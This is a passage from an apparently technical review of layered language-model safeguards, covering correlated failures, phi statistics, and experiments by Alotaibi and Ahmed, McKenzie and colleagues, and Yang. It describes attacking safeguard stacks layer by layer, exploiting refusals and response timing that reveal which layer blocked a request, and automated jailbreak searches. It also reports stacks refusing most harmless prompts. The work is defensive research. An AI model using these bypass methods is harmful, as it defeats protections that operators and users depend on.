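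| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the three techniques that are easiest to adopt is risky, because those techniques have nearly the same listed weaknesses. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one listed weakness, dangerous generalisation. Nobody yet knows whether the two work together, or whether debate works in practice. Dung and Mai also want more research on generalisation, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

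They call the analysis exploratory, and some of the marks in their table are questionable. For example, they suggest in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in the table. A "yes" means only that the technique has some real chance of failing under that condition. Two techniques with the same "yes" might fail together almost always or only occasionally, so we can't get a value for phi from the table.

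The seven conditions do not include an attacker who rewords a request until it gets through. The favourable row for representation engineering is therefore not evidence that a harm signal and a second safeguard would withstand the same attack.

### What a persistent attacker changes

A miss rate describes a single request, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance $q$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

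$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a safeguard misses 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, chance of getting past it at least once. Adding a second safeguard that also misses 1% reduces this to about 5% if the two safeguards' misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, the chance is 42%, so a correlation that looks negligible for one request can matter a lot over a long attack.

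Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A 1% success rate could mean that every request has a 1% chance on each try, or that 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a request 500 times doesn't help the attacker. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise the chance of success on later attempts, so the formula understates the danger.

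Layers of safeguards multiply an attacker's work only if refusals don't reveal which layer blocked the attempt. Suppose an attacker has to defeat two layers with separate parts of an input, and one variation in 100 works against each. If the refusal shows which layer blocked the attempt, the attacker can defeat one layer and then the other, in about 200 attempts on average. If all refusals look alike, the attacker has to get both parts right at once, which takes about 10,000 attempts. With three layers, the figures are 300 and a million.

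McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, attacked a layered pipeline one component at a time and got harmful answers to 71% of the requests in a test set on which existing attacks had never succeeded. They recommend several changes:

- Make every refusal look the same, whether it comes from a classifier or the model. For instance, the model itself can write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request.
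- Run every stage even after an early one has flagged the request, so that the response time doesn't show where the block occurred.
- Restrict access to the safeguard models and their close relatives, including through moderation services that outsiders can query.
- Build safeguards from private training data or an unreleased base model, so that outsiders can't easily make a good copy to practise on.

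The last two matter because hiding the layers isn't enough. An attack prepared on a different pipeline, without querying the target, still succeeded 33% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues also chose an output classifier that reads only the model's reply. If it read the prompt as well, an input that deceives the prompt classifier might deceive it too. Anthropic's output classifier reads both, which helps against attacks where the prompt and the reply each look harmless alone, but gives the two classifiers a common weakness. The better choice presumably depends on the kind of attack a service faces.

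### False refusals, delay and expense

Since any layer can block a request, each added layer can only increase false refusals. If two safeguards wrongly flag shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of harmless requests, the stack wrongly refuses

$$f_1 + f_2 - P(\text{both flag})$$

Overlap in false alarms helps the defender. Two safeguards that each flag 1% of harmless requests will together refuse 1% if they flag the same requests, and 2% if they flag entirely different ones. Seven independent safeguards at 1% each will refuse 6.8%. Ideally, a second safeguard would miss different attacks than the first but flag the same harmless requests.

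Testing safeguards one at a time can underestimate how many harmless prompts they will refuse together. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately and predicted from the results that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts. It refused 83%. One possible reason is that some layers altered the prompt or the model's instructions, so later layers received different input than when they were tested alone. Many of the test prompts resembled harmful requests, so the refusal rate on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower.

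A fair comparison between a stack of safeguards and a single safeguard should give both the same total false-refusal rate. Suppose a safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests when it flags 1% of harmless ones, and 6% when a lower threshold makes it flag 2%. Adding a second, equally good safeguard at 1% also brings false refusals to about 2%. If the two safeguards' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5% of harmful requests, which is hardly better than lowering the threshold on one safeguard. If the correlation is 0.2, the pair misses 2.8%, and the second safeguard is clearly worth having.

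The pipeline that McKenzie and colleagues attacked was allowed to refuse up to 15% of harmless requests, which they consider far too many for most real services. A lower limit would have weakened the defence.

When layers run one after another, their delays also add up. Running them at the same time avoids most of the waiting but not the extra computation. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a summary of the same work, McKenzie and colleagues point out that if a service displays a reply as the model writes it, the user may read part of a harmful answer before an output filter detects it. Holding back the reply prevents this but makes every user wait.

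Hiding which layer blocked a request can conflict with saving money. In a cascade, the larger classifier runs only when the probe's score is high enough, so an attacker can infer a high score from a noticeably slow response. Running the larger classifier on every request would close this leak but lose most of the savings. Adding a fixed delay would cost less, but it would also slow down harmless requests.

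A developer who can't multiply the safeguards' miss rates has to test the whole stack, and confirming a very low failure rate takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. The test inputs also have to resemble those the system will receive in use. A developer can sample ordinary traffic to meet that condition, but an attacker who adapts to the stack will send requests that the sample doesn't contain.

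## Measurements of whether safeguards fail together

A developer needs a measured correlation to use the joint-failure formula, and researchers have only recently begun to measure it for language-model safeguards. In the most detailed attempt so far, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared written rules with language models as checks on AI agents' actions, in tests where nobody tried to evade the checks.

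### Seven safeguards and three questions

Alotaibi and Ahmed protected two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, with about 7 billion weights each. Llama 2 refuses far more readily than Vicuna. The results below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

Five of the safeguards can block a prompt: a likelihood filter that detects improbable text, a statistic that detects unusual tokens, a probe on an early layer, a probe on a middle layer, and an 8-billion-parameter guard model that also checks replies. The other two change how the model answers. One adds instructions that encourage refusal. The other has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever is more common.

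Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search against each safeguard separately and against the undefended model. For each of 100 harmful requests, the search looked for a prompt that would get past the safeguard and still get a harmful answer. It adapted its prompts based on whether the safeguard blocked them and how likely the model was to begin its reply by agreeing. A separate language model judged the answers. The researchers repeated the whole experiment three times with different random choices.

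They point out that researchers can mean three different things when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- Are the same requests vulnerable when an attacker works on each safeguard separately?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same input?
- What gets through when the attacker works on the assembled stack?

Attacking safeguards separately can give a different answer from attacking them together. One wording of a malware request might get past a probe and another might get past the guard model, while no wording gets past both. Each safeguard then fails on that request when attacked separately, but the two together block every wording of it. The joint-failure formula applies to safeguards that examine the same input, so correlations from separate attacks shouldn't be used in it.

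### Two runs of the same attack

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 under separate attacks. Two runs of the attack on the undefended model had an average phi of 0.620, so the figures for the pairs are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

The search succeeded on 74% of requests against the undefended model. If two runs were unrelated, both would succeed on about 55 of the 100 requests. At a phi of 0.620, both succeed on about 67, because some requests are easier to get answered than others and both runs succeed on the easy ones.

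Five pairs of safeguards exceeded 0.620, but by at most 0.026. The three comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so the experiment can't distinguish any of the pairs from a repeat of the same attack.

This result arose because most of these safeguards hardly affected the attack. Searching against a safeguard that does nothing amounts to running the undefended attack again, so two such safeguards should have a phi near 0.620. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether two effective safeguards would fail together.

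The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110. That looks like independence, but the guard model let through only 3% of attacks, which limits how high phi can go. The likelihood filter let through 72%. If every request that beats the guard model also beats the filter, both fail on 3% of requests, and

$$\phi = \frac{0.03 - 0.03 \times 0.72}{\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97 \times 0.72 \times 0.28}} \approx 0.11$$

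Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a phi of 0.11 between the guard model and the filter. In this case, that value means complete overlap, so the filter stopped none of the nine attempts that got past the guard model.

### How much request difficulty explains

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated each request's difficulty from how often the attack succeeded on it with no safeguard present. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average phi among the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. They also fitted a statistical model in which safeguards share only the difficulty of the requests. It predicted a phi of 0.487, 83% of the observed value.

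None of this makes the safeguards independent. A stack of safeguards lets through any request that all of them miss, whether they miss it because they share a design or because that kind of request gets past safeguards easily. Multiplying their failure rates would still overstate the protection.

The remaining 0.171 doesn't establish a shared mechanism either. Three undefended runs give only a coarse estimate of a request's difficulty, so the remainder probably still includes some of the effect of difficulty. The model that judged the answers could also have made the same mistakes for both safeguards.

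The results do not rule out a shared mechanism either, because adjusting for difficulty could hide one. Suppose attackers can easily get some requests answered because the model's harm signal is weak on them. A probe that reads this signal will tend to miss the same requests. The adjustment would count this shared weakness as difficulty, although it is what a test for a single target should detect. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that testing for a common cause inside the model would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

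The two probes are the pair most likely to share a mechanism, since they read the same model and learned from the same examples. Their phi was the highest of any pair, both before the adjustment (0.646) and after it (0.268). But neither probe blocked any of the prompts that the search produced on Vicuna, so their correlation doesn't show whether an attacker who beats one working probe also beats another.

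The share that difficulty explains isn't a constant. It was 34% on Llama 2, and 48% on Vicuna with a different kind of attack.

### What each safeguard contributed

The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna. The static attack was the same for every safeguard. In the second attack, a language model proposed the prompts and revised them after seeing the replies. The last column gives false refusals on 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

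| Safeguard | Main attack | Second attack | Static attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0% | 8% |
| Unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% | 32% | 15% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% | 29% | 26% |
| Added instructions | 75% | 7% | 13% | 39% |
| Altered copies | 65% | 19% | 5% | 20% |
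| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 0% | 26% |

Against the main attack, the guard model provided nearly all the protection, cutting success from 74% to 3%. The second attack got past it 19% of the time, although it tried a median of 24 prompts per request while the main attack tried 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard model stopped the other 81% of these attempts, but it may have added very little, because 78% failed with no safeguard at all. The comparison is slightly unfair to the safeguards, because each search against a safeguard continued from prompts that the undefended search had already found.

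The added instructions had no effect on the main attack but were the most effective safeguard against the second. A developer who tested only the main attack would have kept the guard model and dropped the instructions.

These rates probably understate the attacks' success somewhat. One of the researchers read 618 of the replies, mostly ones that were hard for the automated judge to classify, and labeled 494 as harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. When human labels replaced the automated ones where available, phi between undefended runs became 0.594, and no pair without the guard model had a higher value.

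### An accurate probe that blocked nothing

The middle-layer probe had an AUC of 0.93, so it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording.

The probe blocked none of the 300 prompts that the main attack produced on Vicuna. The attack lowered the score by 66.4 points on average, and even the highest-scoring prompt, at −10.5, was well below the threshold of −5.2. Because AUC measures how well a probe ranks the prompts in one test set, it doesn't show how far an attacker can move the score.

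On Llama 2, the probe blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts in one repetition. Without a defense, the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests, so the probe mostly blocked prompts for requests that Llama 2 would have refused anyway.

The early-layer probe was much less accurate, with an AUC of 0.64. It separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful from harmless requests, so it had apparently learned to recognise subject matter or style. The middle-layer probe had a related problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary instructions, but it flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

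### Testing every safeguard on the same prompts

To test whether safeguards fail on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one repetition of the eight searches and ran every safeguard on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe work in very different ways, but they had a phi of exactly 1. Neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so the model gave the same replies with either one in place. Each also had a phi of 1 when compared with using no safeguard.

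Comparison with the undefended model shows that two of the safeguards had no effect. Without that comparison, the results would have looked like a severe shared weakness. Two more safeguards had almost no effect. The statistic for unusual tokens blocked 7 of the prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30, while the guard model blocked 786.

The researchers ran this part of the experiment only once, so there is no estimate of how much the correlations would vary between runs.

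### Attacking the assembled stack

With all seven safeguards in place, the main attack succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts (2.3%), compared with 9 of 300 (3.0%) for the guard model alone. The difference is much too small to distinguish from chance. The other six safeguards added no measurable protection against this attack, and false refusals rose from 26% to 83%.

Without the guard model, the remaining six safeguards together let through 57.3% of requests, a modest improvement on the 64.7% that the best of them let through alone. Counting the requests on which all six failed separately predicted a rate of 47.3%, ten points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards. Each pair let through 7 to 9 points more than predicted and at least as much as its better member alone.

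They attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance could produce much of it. A search sometimes fails on a request that another run of the same search would succeed on. The prediction counts a request as a joint failure only if every separate search succeeds, while the assembled stack faces just one search, so chance misses lower the predicted rate more. On the undefended model, a single run succeeds on 74% of requests, and two runs both succeed on about 67%. That 7-point difference is about as large as the gap for the pairs, even though no safeguards are involved.

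The stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Chance can't explain the difference, because those prompts involve no search and the results were identical in all three repetitions. The stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused all but two.

A weak search for attacks can also make a stack of safeguards look far safer than it is. In an earlier version of the study, results from testing the six safeguards separately predicted that 19% of attacks would get past the stack, but the search against the assembled stack found no successful prompt. After the researchers revised the experiment, the same kind of stack let through more than half of the attacks.

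On Llama 2, the seven-safeguard stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts in the two test sets. The undefended model already refused most of those prompts. With the guard model removed from the stack, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, slightly more than the 5.3% that got past the best single safeguard.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

An AI agent can run commands and change files, so some systems check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang tested such checks on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One check was a set of rules that match patterns in a command's text. The others were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

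Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed about 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the dangerous actions got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent misses.

Yang expresses such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would miss as little as the stack does. For $k$ layers with miss rates $p_1, \dots, p_k$,

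$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\frac{1}{k}\left(\ln p_1 + \dots + \ln p_k\right)}$$

For the two judges,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.052}{\ln 0.105} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.3$$

Two judges therefore give about as much protection as 1.3 independent ones. The rules and the judge together give about as much as 2.1 independent safeguards. This is slightly above 2 because fewer actions got past both than would be expected if their misses were independent, though the difference is less than one action.

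The measure is harder to interpret when the judges' miss rates differ. The OpenAI judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions, and the judge it was paired with missed 10.5%. Even if the second judge caught none of the actions the OpenAI judge missed, the pair would still miss only 1.4% and score 1.3. The pair's measured score was 1.4, barely above that minimum.

Across all the pairs, two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules paired with a judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1. Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company. When Yang added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, its pairs with the other judges counted as 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

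The rules and the judge both missed the same seven actions. A count that small is compatible with a true joint miss rate from 0.5% to 2.6%, so their misses could still be correlated. The data didn't meet the criteria Yang had set in advance for concluding that the rules and the judges were independent. On a separate collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about halfway between complete overlap and the level expected if they were independent.

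### Why accuracy did not predict the added protection

In Yang's data, the two judges together missed 29 of the 560 dangerous actions. A third check helps only if it catches some of those 29, so its overall recall doesn't measure how much it adds. A check that caught only the other 531 would have 95% recall and add nothing, while a check with 5% recall could catch everything the judges missed if it caught those 29.

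An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own misses by 20%, but the judges had already caught every additional action it caught. A second rule engine missed 85.7% of dangerous actions but caught some that groups of three judges had missed.

Yang also took each group of three judges and added either the fourth judge or the original rules. Across the four groups, the fourth judge caught 21 more actions and the rules caught 31 more, although the rules were less accurate than most of the judges. The rules may not have this advantage on other data. On a set of cloud and identity actions, they missed 53%, so even if their misses were independent of a judge's, they would let through about half of what the judge missed.

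Harm detectors show the same problem. Karne found that Llama Guard 3 caught only 5% of 105 harmful requests that a model had answered. After further training on indirectly worded requests, it caught 90%, though its false refusals on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 13.3%.

A probe and a separate guard model can miss many of the same disguised requests. For each model they tested, Mishra and colleagues counted between 366 and 568 reworded requests that the model answered and that both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 let through. Few of the supposed answers they examined gave harmful help, so not all of these cases are dangerous failures.

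### What a test of independence has to control for

Yang finds that the judges' correlations are similar to those in the first version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The similarity means little, because one set comes from repeated attacks and the other from labelled actions with no attacker. To learn whether two safeguards share a weakness, researchers have to account for several other reasons they might fail together.

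Two safeguards can fail together because an attack tends to succeed on the same requests every time. Repeating the attack on the undefended model gives a baseline for this tendency, but two runs aren't enough. On Llama 2, the three comparisons between runs gave phi values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. No pair of safeguards exceeded the baseline from the first two runs, but at least one did once the third run was included.

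*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses a similar baseline for models that review work for errors. Repeated reviews by one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Changing the model did lower the overlap here, though differences in how many errors each model finds could also lower it.

Some variation in replies comes from the computers running the model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that, at one common level of numerical precision, changing only the number of prompts processed at once altered 25% of replies within the first 20 tokens. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of replies changed when they reran identical prompts. Without repeat runs, researchers could mistake such changes for differences between safeguards.

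Difficulty is harder to control for, because its estimated effect depends on how researchers measure it. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from the mistakes of checks outside the pair. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other checks Yang used and what counted as a miss.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained a much smaller figure with a different measure. Nine language models judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, and their errors had an average phi of 0.39. For a majority vote, this makes them worth about

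$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent judges. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item. This explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Items that divide people may not be the ones that confuse language models, so the small figure doesn't contradict the 71% that Alotaibi and Ahmed found with a measure based on the model itself.

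Researchers also need to separate correlation from accuracy, since either can change the number of joint failures. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs of open models on true and false statements. Both models in a pair accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time when measured by their written answers and 9.1% when measured with probes. The probes' errors were just as correlated as the written answers' errors, so the probes failed together less often only because they were more accurate.

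Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, but reduced joint errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint errors rose slightly. The joint-failure formula shows why a drop in correlation of this size has little effect. If two safeguards each miss 10% of requests, lowering phi from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering both miss rates to 8%, with phi still at 0.36, also reduces joint misses to 3.3%.

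The definition of a miss can change the result too. Yang's OpenAI judge often referred an action to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The model behind a judge can also change during a test. In 50 of 112 batches, the service used an older version of one Anthropic model instead of the version Yang had requested, and the switch was visible only in a log of every call.

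The effect of safeguards also depends on the model they protect. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a simulated control room, the same set of safeguards lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points with one model and raised it by 9.8 points with another. A correlation between safeguard failures that was measured with one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

An adaptive attacker can change the correlation between safeguards' failures by searching for inputs that every safeguard misses. Yang's results don't cover this case. Neither does the low correlation between the probe and the classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++, which was measured on recorded attacks on other systems. Testing the safeguards together against several kinds of adaptive attack measures joint failures directly, without having to predict them from a correlation.

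Good safeguards are the hardest to study because they seldom fail. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks. In a test with 1,000 attacks, we would expect 0.1 joint misses if phi is zero and 1.1 if it is 0.1, a difference too small to detect reliably. With 10,000 attacks, we would expect 1 and 11 joint misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 requests, and they regard measuring correlation between effective safeguards as an open problem.
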